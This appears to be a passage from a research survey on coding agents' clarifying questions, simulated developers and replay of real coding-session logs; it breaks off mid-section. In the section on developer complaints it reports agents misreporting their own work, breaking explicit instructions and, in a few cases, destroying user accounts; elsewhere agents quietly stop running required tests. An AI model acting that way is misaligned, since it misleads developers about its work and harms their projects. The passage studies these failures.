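Even when a late answer lets the agent complete the task, the agent has already wasted work. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0.7 when the message came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. These counts are upper limits on the waste, because they include searches that gave the agent useful information.

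Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the simulated office, to see when agents ask questions on their own. The agents had an ask tool and a warning that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues judge these questions far too late for missing goals, but they base this on curves that include the other benchmarks. Their experiment on the same office tasks found no reliable effect of timing for missing goals. Sonnet also finished more sessions than GPT-5.2, 11% against 3%, although it asked later and less often.

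An agent can't ask about everything at the start because it won't yet have seen most gaps like those in HiL-Bench. It can confirm the goal first and raise other gaps as soon as it finds them, and the MCP-Atlas results support this approach.

### Which answers help

A useful question asks for information that the agent needs and the user can provide. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both conditions on SWE-bench Verified issues. They identified six kinds of missing information from annotators' comments on 112 vague issues, then used GPT-5 to rewrite complete issues so that each lacked one to three of those kinds. Across 700 issues, the rewriting lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%.

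They estimated the importance of each kind with Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among several contributors. A statistical model predicts success from the kinds of information present. The Shapley value of a kind is the change in the prediction when that kind is added, averaged over all the orders in which the kinds could be added. Scaled to add up to 1, the results were:

| Information | Weight |
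|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of the failure | 0.34 |
| How to implement the fix | 0.18 |
| Versions and environment | 0.16 |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.14 |
| Expected behaviour | 0.11 |
| Outside references | 0.07 |

An error message often points to a file or function, which may be why it ranks first. But the margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative. The weights also measure only how strongly the prediction depends on each kind of information, not the direction of the effect.

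Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information users most often leave out is not what agents most need. In the paper's text, 65% of the vague issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, but the table reverses these percentages. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful, and much of their argument fails.

They call a question answerable if the complete issue contains an answer that the shortened one lacks. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see or copy, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls leading to an error), the Python version or a ten-line script that shows the problem. Questions about the order in which internal components run were usually unanswerable. This definition only approximates what real users can answer. One user could run a command and report output that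 the original issue never mentioned, while another might not know how to produce a stack trace.

### Training models to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The model earned 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received the share of blockers it had found as a bonus at the end. With four blockers, a relevant question adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, so asking raises the expected reward even when most questions are wasted, as long as the chance of a relevant one exceeds about 15%.

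Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and helped the model solve more tasks. Training on either domain alone also improved questions in the other, though by less than training in the same domain. This suggests that the model learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague. Each domain had only 30 test tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by over three points. Every task also contained at least three blockers, so the model might have learned to expect gaps everywhere, and only a test with tasks without blockers could rule that out.

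Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small separate model, CLARITI, to write all its questions before the coding agent starts. Running the coding agent for every set of questions would have cost too much, so they rewarded four properties of the questions instead:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the issue. Diversity is the share that are not near-copies of other questions, including those about other issues. Answerability is the share that can be answered from the full issue, and relevance weights each question by the kind of information it seeks. A set of questions that scores too low on any one property gets no reward.

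The researchers then gave the answers to the same coding agent and counted how many of 250 issues it solved:

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Share of the gap recovered | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hidden) | 22.4% | – | 0 | – |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 9% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 10% | 2.5 | 34% |
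| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 38% | 5.2 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 50% | 2.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 69% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 75% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Full issue | 41.6% | – | – | – |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three issues, too few to be meaningful, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Here the training did lead to more finished work, though the question scores alone would have been a poor predictor of that improvement. Before reinforcement learning, CLARITI's questions were as answerable and relevant as GPT-5's, yet they recovered only 9% of the gap, partly because it asked so few.

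Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the poor result without the answerability reward to unanswerable questions, which they say harm the coding agent. This explanation is doubtful because GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions, with the same share unanswerable, and helped considerably more.

In *CLEAT*, released in October 2026, the reward depends on the finished work. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, stop a conversation at some point and let the model continue from there several times. In some continuations it first asks about a chosen detail, and in the others it carries on as it sees fit. Then:

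value of the question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

This measure depends on how well the model uses the answer, unlike the textbook value of information, so Huang and colleagues keep measuring it as the model learns. A second, smaller model learns to predict the value, and the agent asks only when the prediction is above zero.

With simulated users, training raised Qwen3-4B's score on a travel-planning test from 26.7% to 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. On customer-service tasks from *τ²-Bench*, the lead over the best alternative was only 0.8 to 2.5 points, about as much as scores varied between training runs. In a test of requests with missing information, the model's final answer was correct in 48.4% of tasks, but it had settled every required point in only 34.9%, so in at least 13% of tasks it reached the right answer without settling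 every required point.

None of these tests involved a coding agent. Applying the method to one would require running many continuations from the same half-finished project, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoided by rewarding the questions instead.

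## Coding sessions with a simulated developer

In the coding tests described so far, the simulated user mostly waits for questions. Real developers also look at the agent's work, object to parts of it and think of new requirements. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Scale AI released in June 2026, includes a simulated developer who does the same. It has 75 tasks, 25 from each of three single-turn benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE (long, newly written programming tasks) and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas, where the agent reorganizes existing code. Raghavendra and colleagues picked tasks with long, layered instructions, which give the developer plenty to reveal.

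### A busy colleague

A language model plays the developer. It has the complete task description but doesn't know what the tests check, and it is instructed to write like a busy colleague on Slack. It opens with a short, vague request, approves any reasonable plan, and brings up specific requirements only when there is code to look at, raising one problem at a time. If the agent asks several unrelated questions at once, the developer answers one or tells the agent to slow down. If the task description leaves a detail open, the developer lets the agent decide. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this behaviour on the "Expert Nitpicker", the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a collection of recorded coding sessions.

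Whenever the agent sends a message, the simulated developer gets a summary of the changes and can search and read the agent's files, but can't edit them or run tests. The agent uses an ask tool to ask questions and to show the developer its plan and code. It has to save its first plan and every revision. When it submits, the original benchmark's verifier scores the final code.

### One session

One task is to extend kcp-go, a networking library, so that a single connection can carry several independent streams of data. One session went like this:

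1. The developer describes the feature, leaves the file layout to the agent and asks for a quick plan.
2. The agent presents a plan. The developer approves it, but wants the function that starts a session to be able to return an error.
3. The agent saves a first version. The developer inspects it, objects to the configuration and lists the fields it should have.
4. The agent changes the configuration. The developer now wants exactly six traffic counters and no others.
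5. The agent fixes the counters. The developer wants a single method for opening a stream, with the priority as an argument, instead of two methods.
6. The agent merges the methods. The developer notices that a stream has no method for returning its ID, and adds that the IDs must match at both ends of the connection.
7. The agent adds the method and sends the code for another review. A session ends when the developer approves and the agent submits.

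The agent learned all five details by showing its work rather than asking about them. It couldn't easily have asked about some of them, such as the exact names of six counters, before it had written any.

### Half as many solved tasks

Each model attempted the single-turn version once and the multi-turn version twice, with Opus 4.7 playing the developer in one run and GPT 5.5 in the other.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Steps | Cost per run |
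|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 86 → 144 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

One task is worth 1.3 points, so Sonnet's drop is about two tasks and could easily be chance. For Opus 4.8, the 95% confidence interval is 20–34% in the multi-turn version, and the same formula gives 40–62% for its single-turn score. Its drop is clearly larger than chance would explain, and so is GPT 5.5's. For each of the other three models, the two intervals overlap.

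A lucky single-turn run can't explain the two large falls either. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave each model two single-turn attempts at 50 of the same tasks, using a different harness. Opus 4.8 solved 62% and GPT 5.5 solved 51%. Even if both models had failed all the other 25 tasks, they would have scored 41% and 34% on the full set, well above their multi-turn scores.

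### What the first plan covers

Raghavendra and colleagues tracked the agents' progress by having GPT 5.5 split each full task description into a weighted checklist of goals. Sonnet 4.6 then scored the first plan and every revision against this checklist. Some models' first plans covered more than 80% of the goals. Coverage dropped in the first version of the code, partly because the judge scored plans more leniently. It recovered as the developer gave feedback, and ended above 90% on average for GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6.

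Some of the requests weren't very vague, which makes it less surprising that agents could work out 80% of a developer's wishes. In one task, the agent has to stop the book catalogue Open Library from creating duplicate author records. The first message says to match authors by the catalogue's own key first, then by IDs from other sites, then by name and dates, and to merge new IDs and report conflicts. GPT 5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100, largely by working out the details of this message. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19 and left out the merging and conflict reporting, although the message mentioned both.

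Nearly all the solutions that passed the tests covered at least 90% of the goals, but many solutions with high coverage still failed.

### Bugs and forgotten requirements

Raghavendra and colleagues examined 287 failed runs and had GPT 5.5 label the causes, with more than one label allowed per run. About a third of the labels were technical bugs, and another third were requirements the developer had stated but the agent forgot. Misunderstandings made up 14%, and requirements the developer never stated made up 12%. The remaining labels, roughly 7%, were regressions, where a new change broke something that had worked.

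In a failed run on the kcp-go task, the agent knew what the developer wanted but wrote code that removed streams too early and left one of the six counters at zero. A typical forgotten requirement comes from Kombu, a messaging library. The developer wanted the program to notify a consumer (a process that receives messages) when it lost its place to another. The agent also had to add a function for promoting a consumer by hand, but the function it wrote did not notify the consumer that lost its place.

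The agent failed to apply the notification rule to a new function, though it may well have been able to repeat the rule if asked. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), citing the TriggerBench benchmark, reports that models find it much harder to act on a standing rule when the occasion arises than to recall a stated fact, and that they get worse at it as the context grows. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes the same problem, observed while building a harness: an agent told to run the tests after every edit does so at first, then quietly stops after about 20 tool calls, although the instruction is still in its context. The builders saw this consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, and the sessions in SWE-Interact averaged 144 to 425 steps.

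Their remedy is to have the harness insert a reminder when needed, for example by listing an unfinished item when the agent is about to declare the work done. If such reminders work as well as the builders report, some of the forgetting in SWE-Interact comes from the harness as well as the model.

The 12% of labels for unstated requirements are probably the benchmark's fault. In one case, the tests called a function with one argument, and the developer had only ever described it with two. Correcting such cases would reduce the fall but not remove it. If 12% of Opus 4.8's failed runs had succeeded, its score would rise by about 9 points to 35%, still 15 points below its single-turn score. (The true share of affected runs may be higher than 12%, because a run can have several labels.)

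### Changing the developer

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral developer, who has no rules about tone or gradual disclosure and gives the requirements when the agent asks. In the kcp-go task, this developer gave the full specification in the first message and approved the first version of the code. The next table compares the neutral developer with the nitpicker played by each of the two models.

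| Model | Single-turn | Neutral developer | Nitpicker (Opus 4.7) | Nitpicker (GPT 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

Compared with the neutral developer, the nitpicker played by Opus 4.7 lowered the scores of four of the five models by 3 to 7 points and nearly doubled their number of exchanges. But Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had already lost about 20 points with the neutral developer, so most of their drop from the single-turn version doesn't come from getting the requirements one at a time. One possible cause is that the developer rewords the description and drops details that the tests check, while the single-turn agent reads the exact text. The neutral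 developer may also approve code too soon.

The model that plays the developer also affects the results. GPT 5.5 usually inspected the agent's files about four to five times as often as Opus 4.7 did and spread its requests over more messages. When GPT 5.5 replaced Opus 4.7 as the developer, the Opus 4.8 agent solved six more tasks and moved ahead of the GPT 5.5 agent. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that closer criticism leads to better final code, but only two of the five agents improved, and each combination of developer and agent had only one run.

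Both versions of the nitpicker keep the same style throughout. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, object to this, because real developers change how they write from one message to the next. In 13,530 sessions from a company's coding assistant, only 19% opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause, and fewer than 1% stayed that way for five turns. The objection only partly applies to SWE-Interact, whose developer starts vaguely. In their own test of 50 tasks, Wu and colleagues compared a developer who was always clear and correct with one whose style changed. They used a score that falls with every extra turn the agent needs:

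score = (K + 1 − k) / K if all tests pass, otherwise 0

K is the maximum number of turns and k is the number used, where a turn without a code change counts as half a turn. With the changing developer, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 0.656 to 0.580, Claude Opus 5's fell only from 0.688 to 0.668, and Kimi-K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. The choice of persona can favour one agent over another.

### Why poor questions explain only part of the fall

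When a tester removes a fact from a task, as in *Ambig-SWE*, the agent can recover it by asking the right question. In a session like the one on kcp-go, the agent gets most requirements whether or not it asks, but only after it has written code. It then has to revise that code without breaking it, keep earlier requirements in mind and continue until the developer is satisfied. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer could say anything else, and better questions would not have fixed that. The bugs and forgotten requirements, which make up about two thirds of all labels, also concern things the agent already knew.

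Testers can also use these sessions to measure rework. Raghavendra and colleagues add up the lines changed in all revisions, subtract the lines changed in the final version, and divide the result by the lines changed in the final version. An agent that changes 300 lines in total to produce a 100-line change has an overhead of 200%. Opus 4.8 had the lowest overhead, which means less code for the developer to review.

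Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCodeBench*, tested whether models do worse because they receive information late. They added requirements that suit a particular kind of user, such as a shop owner who can't install software and needs a way to undo the change. GPT-6 Luna completed the task and met all the added requirements in 19% of 100 cases when the user revealed them gradually, and in 20% when the first message contained them all. Without the added requirements, it completed 45%. In this benchmark, the added requirements seem to matter far more than their timing. These results come from one run of one model. Wang and colleagues had also looked for tasks that this model could solve only without the added requirements, which exaggerates the gap between 19% and 45%.

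Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) point out in *SWE-DIVE* that more turns can also make a task easier, because each step is smaller. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the simulated developer sees the test results after every turn and can point to what still fails. GPT-6 Astra had solved 12.5% of the 72 tasks after one turn and 81.9% after eight, while Claude Fable 5.1 went from 31.9% to 76.4%. SWE-Interact's simulated developer can't run tests and may approve code that doesn't work, so part of the difference between the two benchmarks is how much the developer knows.

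Developers also edit the code themselves, which none of these simulated users do. Tan and colleagues inserted a small, plausible but wrong user edit, along with a message about it, while the agent was working. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowered the success rate of nine models by 7.7 points on average. In 63% of the runs that failed as a result, the agent had left the user's mistake in place. The agent could have asked about the edit, but only after noticing that it conflicted with the task.

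### When the task exists only in the conversation

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) makes questions more important by giving the agent almost no information at the start. It replaces each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single sentence based on the issue's title, such as a request for help with one argument of a function. Llama 3.3 70B plays the user, who knows the full issue but not the solution. The simulated user is instructed never to volunteer information, and it can't see the agent's files or run code.

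Each simulated user has one of five personalities, such as a cautious one who wants to understand every change or an impatient one who answers with pasted error messages. The model that plays the user also checks each reply before sending it for faults such as invented facts or claims to have run code, and rewrites it if necessary. People who reviewed 120 conversations found no faults in the simulated user's replies in 97.5% of them, compared with 82.5% without this check.

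King and Flanigan compared three agents built on the OpenHands harness: the standard agent, one instructed to ask about ambiguities, and their own, which works from a form. Their agent classifies the issue, lists the details it needs (for a bug, perhaps the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce it), marks the missing ones as unknown, and fills them in by asking.

| Model | Standard | Told to ask | With a form |
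|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Average | 32.9% | 44.1% | 46.9% |

The "3–14%" improvement King and Flanigan report is the difference between these averages in percentage points. Most of the 14 points comes from telling the agent to ask questions, and the form adds about 3. With Devstral, the form did worse than the simpler instructions.

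In one example, the form helped by leading the agent to propose a behavior. The agent needed to know what a function should do with an argument that wasn't a set. It suggested converting the argument, and the user replied that the function should reject it. The agent without a form asked only which types to accept, and it left out the check for non-sets.

The agents used the answers. When King and Flanigan made the user unavailable after the first message on a sample of 50 issues, success with the form fell by 10 to 28 points. Even so, the models solved 26–44% of the issues from one sentence and the code. Some solutions are easy to infer. For example, an agent asked to support an option in two database functions doesn't need to ask questions when a third function already has it. Memorized fixes may also have helped, as in *Ambig-SWE*.

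An LLM judge scored each conversation from 1 to 3 on naturalness (whether the agent is easy to talk to) and coherence (whether its messages lead logically towards a solution). People rated 360 of the conversations on the same scales. Where their ratings showed a significant difference between two agents, the judge ranked the pair the same way every time for naturalness and 84% of the time for coherence. Naturalness had no clear connection with success. GPT-5 scored low on naturalness because it often repeated parts of its own instructions in messages to the user or didn't end the conversation properly.

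King and Flanigan conclude that better coders are not always better at dialogue. Their main evidence is that GPT-5-mini did as well as GPT-5, but this happened only when the agents had instructions to ask questions. With the standard agent, GPT-5 was 13 points ahead, and GPT-5-mini's conversations averaged only 2.1 turns. With the form, GPT-5-mini led by four issues out of 500. It did slightly better on issues that take a person less than 15 minutes, while GPT-5 did slightly better on those that take more than an hour. The results support the conclusion that GPT-5's advantage in coding disappeared, but not that GPT-5-mini is better at dialogue.

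King and Flanigan trace some of GPT-5's failures to asking too many questions at once. In one issue, a function that combines several prediction models crashed if one of them was missing and the data was weighted. GPT-5 asked five questions, and the user answered two but not the important one, about what should happen to the missing model. GPT-5 didn't ask it again and wrote code that skips the missing model. GPT-5-mini asked two questions, was told that the function should raise an error, and made it do so. King and Flanigan count only GPT-5-mini's solution as correct. The example is odd because the user had complained that the function fails, and after GPT-5-mini's change it still fails, though with a clearer message. The simulated user may have given GPT-5-mini the wrong answer.

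## Records of real coding sessions and their replay

The simulated developers described so far follow researchers' instructions. Logs of real sessions record how developers behave without such instructions. Researchers have also begun to replay these sessions with new agents to estimate how the same developer would have responded to those agents.

### Whose sessions these are

The best-known public collection is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents alongside the code. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages from 589 people. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% come from Entire's own repository.

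In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories as text files. They found 11,579 chats with Cursor and GitHub Copilot that developers had put in public repositories. Two thirds of these repositories had a single contributor.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the company's own records, including 500,000 Claude Code sessions. This sample includes users who don't publish their conversations, but it covers only one product. Claude labelled the sessions, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read them to check the labels.

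### How sessions begin

In the Cursor and Copilot chats, developers usually described the task in their first messages but seldom specified all of it. They refined the request as they responded to the assistant's output.

Raghavendra and colleagues cite SWE-chat as evidence that first instructions are often brief, incomplete or vague. However, SWE-chat labels the purpose of each message and the user's style over the whole session, not how complete the first message is. The "expert nitpicker" that SWE-Interact imitates is one of these styles. Two people agreed on a session's style 79% of the time, and the model that labelled the full collection matched the agreed answers 69% of the time.

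For a more direct measure, Kim and colleagues listed 491 separate things that developers wanted in 89 recorded sessions. Developers raised 291 of these (59%) only after something else had happened, most often the completion of an earlier request. An agent might not have learned of these 291 by asking at the start, because the developers may not have thought of them yet.

Sessions with agents that run in the cloud often start without a typed prompt. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers sessions of GitHub's Copilot agent, of which 42% began with a comment or review on a proposed code change, 18% with an assigned issue, and only about a fifth with a typed prompt. A developer who assigns an issue and then steps away can't answer the agent's questions quickly.

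### How often agents ask and people object

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts. Agents asked for clarification more often on requests to write or change code (6.8% of turns) than on requests to explain or test it (2.7%).

By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%.

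The interruption rates in the two studies are fairly close, so the disagreement is mainly about how often the agent asks. The users and the periods differ, and the definition of a question may too. The example of a question in SWE-chat is a call to Claude Code's ask tool. If Baumann and colleagues counted only those calls, they missed questions that the agent wrote in an ordinary closing message. Anthropic's stops also cover much more than unclear requests:

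| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Even if Anthropic's order is right, interruptions are a small part of how people correct an agent. In SWE-chat, users were ten times as likely to object after the agent had finished as to interrupt it. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Users might have given some of that context earlier if the agent had asked.

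The 46% figure is rough. An LLM judge labelled the messages, and it matched human judgements about whether a message was an objection in 79 of 100 cases. If all its errors went in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The definition of an objection also covers changes of mind, so a message such as "actually, let's do X instead" counts even if the agent did exactly what the developer had asked.

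### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the complaints. It combined 14,789 SpecStory sessions with 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for a total of 20,574. Many of these sessions are also in the two public collections above, so the study doesn't independently confirm their findings.

GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes of "misalignment", which here means a breakdown that the developer visibly corrected or objected to. A second pass kept the 16,118 of 29,896 episodes that had enough evidence in the conversation. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The next table shows what went wrong, separately for agents in a code editor and in a terminal. An episode can have more than one label.

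| Problem | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or restriction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the developer had requested | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

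The editor and terminal sessions involved different agents and probably different tasks, so the setting may not be the cause of the differences.

An ambiguous or incomplete request was a cause of only 15% of the episodes, and a clarifying question would most obviously help in these. In another 11%, the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project, a mistake it could often have fixed by reading more code. In 36%, the agent had no need to ask because the instruction was clear, but it failed to follow it. Some of those instructions were to stop asking for confirmation.

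These shares are approximate, because the cause labels matched the experts' in 72% of a sample and the cause remained unknown in 27% of all episodes. Still, the shares agree with the results of SWE-Interact, where forgotten requirements and bugs caused far more failures than misunderstandings did.

In most of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these 11, an agent helping with passwordless login made changes that destroyed existing user accounts.

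Tang and colleagues report that 91% of the visible resolutions came after the developer objected. This figure is weak evidence of whether agents can correct themselves, because the study includes an episode only if the developer objected. An agent that noticed its mistake first would usually not be counted. Also, only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution.

The number of episodes also depends heavily on the definition. In terminal sessions, Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages, while Baumann and colleagues found objections after 46 in 100 prompts. Tang and colleagues count several complaints about one problem as one episode and drop doubtful cases, so neither figure is a simple error rate.

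### What is missing from a log

Developers choose which tasks to delegate, and one who has learned that an agent is bad at database migrations will probably stop giving it any, so later sessions won't show those failures. Developers also choose which sessions to publish, and Entire saves a session only when the developer commits code. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the average success score would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100 if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and unrecorded, and each deserved a zero. Recorded sessions can also hide failures, because some developers fix a bad edit themselves without complaining.

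The biggest problem with using logs to evaluate clarifying questions is that each log records only one course of events. In one session, a developer asked "could we paginate?" about a page of memes. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The agent had evidently guessed wrong, but the log doesn't show whether it would have done better by asking, or whether the developer would have found the question annoying.

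Comparing sessions with and without clarifying questions doesn't show whether the questions helped. Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, so sessions with questions could turn out worse on average even if every question helped.

### Sending the recorded messages when they fit

Replay is meant to show how a recorded session might have gone with a different agent. The tester restores the code to its state at the start of the session, gives the new agent the developer's first request, and has a simulator continue in the developer's place. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that the recording doesn't determine what the simulator should say when the new agent acts differently from the original one.

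*SWE-Together* has 109 such tasks, selected from 11,260 sessions. It excluded most sessions because they had too little interaction, no recoverable code or an outcome that a tester couldn't check locally. After each agent turn, the simulator gets a summary of what the agent did and either stays silent, which is the default, or sends a message. It can question the agent, redirect it, add a requirement or tell it to look at something outside the code. The simulator has a description of the situation that prompted each later message in the recording, and it waits for a similar situation before sending its version of that message.

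An LLM judge scores the final code against a fixed list of goals, and a run passes with a score of at least 0.85. A separate measure counts how much correction the agent needed:

user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of hints

Of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate (63% of runs) and needed the fewest corrections (1.38 on this measure). MiniMax-2.7 had the lowest pass rate (40%) and needed the most corrections (2.17). Across all seven, the correlation between pass rate and corrections was −0.92. Some of this correlation follows from the design, because the simulator objects to incomplete work and weaker agents leave more work incomplete.

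The simulator conveyed only 71–74% of what the original developers had requested. An agent may have finished some of the remaining work before the simulator could mention it, but it may also have lost points for requirements it was never given. The judge was also strict in another way, passing only 78% of the 93 recorded solutions it could score, partly because some goals concerned the process, such as finding the cause before editing, which can't be checked from finished code.

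Four people who compared real and simulated conversations mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated messages looked natural, but not that the real developer would have sent them to that agent.

### Working out why the developer objected

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim and colleagues replace the developer's recorded messages with new ones from a simulator that tracks the developer's intentions. Language models first read the session and list what the developer wanted, the criteria for accepting the work, and the conditions under which the developer raised or dropped each request. After every agent turn, the simulator checks these criteria and conditions, updates the list, and writes a new message in the developer's style.

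Suppose a developer objected to a premature commit because nobody had tested the change. A new agent makes the same change but waits before committing it. The simulator in *SWE-Together* should not repeat the complaint, because the situation that prompted it hasn't occurred. The simulator in *SWE-WhatIf* should also detect that the agent has met the developer's criterion, and go on to the next request, such as running the tests. If a third agent merged the untested change into the main branch, no recorded message would fit exactly, but the *SWE-WhatIf* simulator could object for the same reason.

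Kim and colleagues give a complete example from a real session. The developer wanted a command to print its help text when someone used it without the right options. The recorded agent started editing, and the developer stopped it and told it to create a branch first. Later, a review of the code suggested adding a hint about why the help text appears, and the developer asked for the hint if it was a small change. The replay went like this:

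1. The new agent's code prints the help text in too many cases. The simulated developer tells it to leave the other cases alone.
2. The agent corrects this, and the simulated developer requests a review with the project's review command.
3. The agent can't run that command, which had not happened in the recording. The simulated developer tells it to review the code itself.
4. The review approves the code without suggesting a hint, so the simulated developer never requests one.

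In another replay, where the review suggested the hint, the simulated developer asked for it. But the first replay also contains a mistake. The real developer insisted on a new branch before any editing, while the simulated one hadn't mentioned a branch by the end of the third turn, when the code was already finished. The model recorded that the developer wanted a branch, but not that it had to come first.

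With this method, a simulated user can answer some questions that the original agent never asked. In the pagination session, the developer's later complaint suggests a preference for page buttons, so the simulated user could give that answer to an agent that asked at the start. It would have no basis for answering if the agent asked how many memes to show per page. Kim and colleagues' simulated user ignores matters the recording gives no evidence about, and it assumes the developer accepted anything they didn't object to. Replay can therefore show what a question would have achieved only if the developer revealed the answer without being asked.

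### Tests on 89 sessions

Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 65 sessions from *SWE-Together* and 24 newer ones from SWE-chat. In each, the developer had objected to something at least once. The simulators first had to write the developer's next message at each point in the recording, and an LLM judge rated how similar it was to the real one in content and style.

| Simulator | One reply | Three replies in a row | Win rate of the careful agent |
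|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |
| *SWE-Together* | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| SWE-Interact's developer | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| Goals only, no persona | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |

The similarity scores run from 0 to 100, so 53 is only a middling match. The lead over *SWE-Together* on single replies is small and comes mostly from style, since the content scores were nearly equal, at 49.5 and 49.0. When the researchers paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages, the two did about equally well.

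The last column reports a more demanding test. Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of the same agent. They told the careful version to avoid the actions that the real developer had objected to, and the other version to repeat them. If the simulator is good, the careful agent should do better. With *SWE-WhatIf*, the careful agent did better on 52 tasks, worse on 23 and the same on 14. With the other three simulators, its win rate wasn't significantly above 50%.

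In 96% of its replays, the *SWE-Together* simulator let the agent carry on at least once when the real developer had stepped in. The *SWE-WhatIf* simulator seldom did this, but in 52% of its replays it asked for extra work that the developer had never wanted, such as another round of checks.

The win rate uses a score that combines success with the number of messages the user has to send. If s is the share of goals met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated developers sent after the opening request, then:

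score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

This score can discourage useful questions. Suppose the real developer sent five further messages. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after three messages scores 0.8 × 6/4 = 120%. If it asks one question, gets the answer in a fourth message and then meets every goal, it still scores 1 × 6/5 = 120%, so asking the question doesn't raise its score even though the answer let it complete the work.

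### Brief and detailed requests

Kim and colleagues used the same score to rank five models on 58 of the tasks. They counted an opening request as brief if it stated at most two of the developer's criteria.

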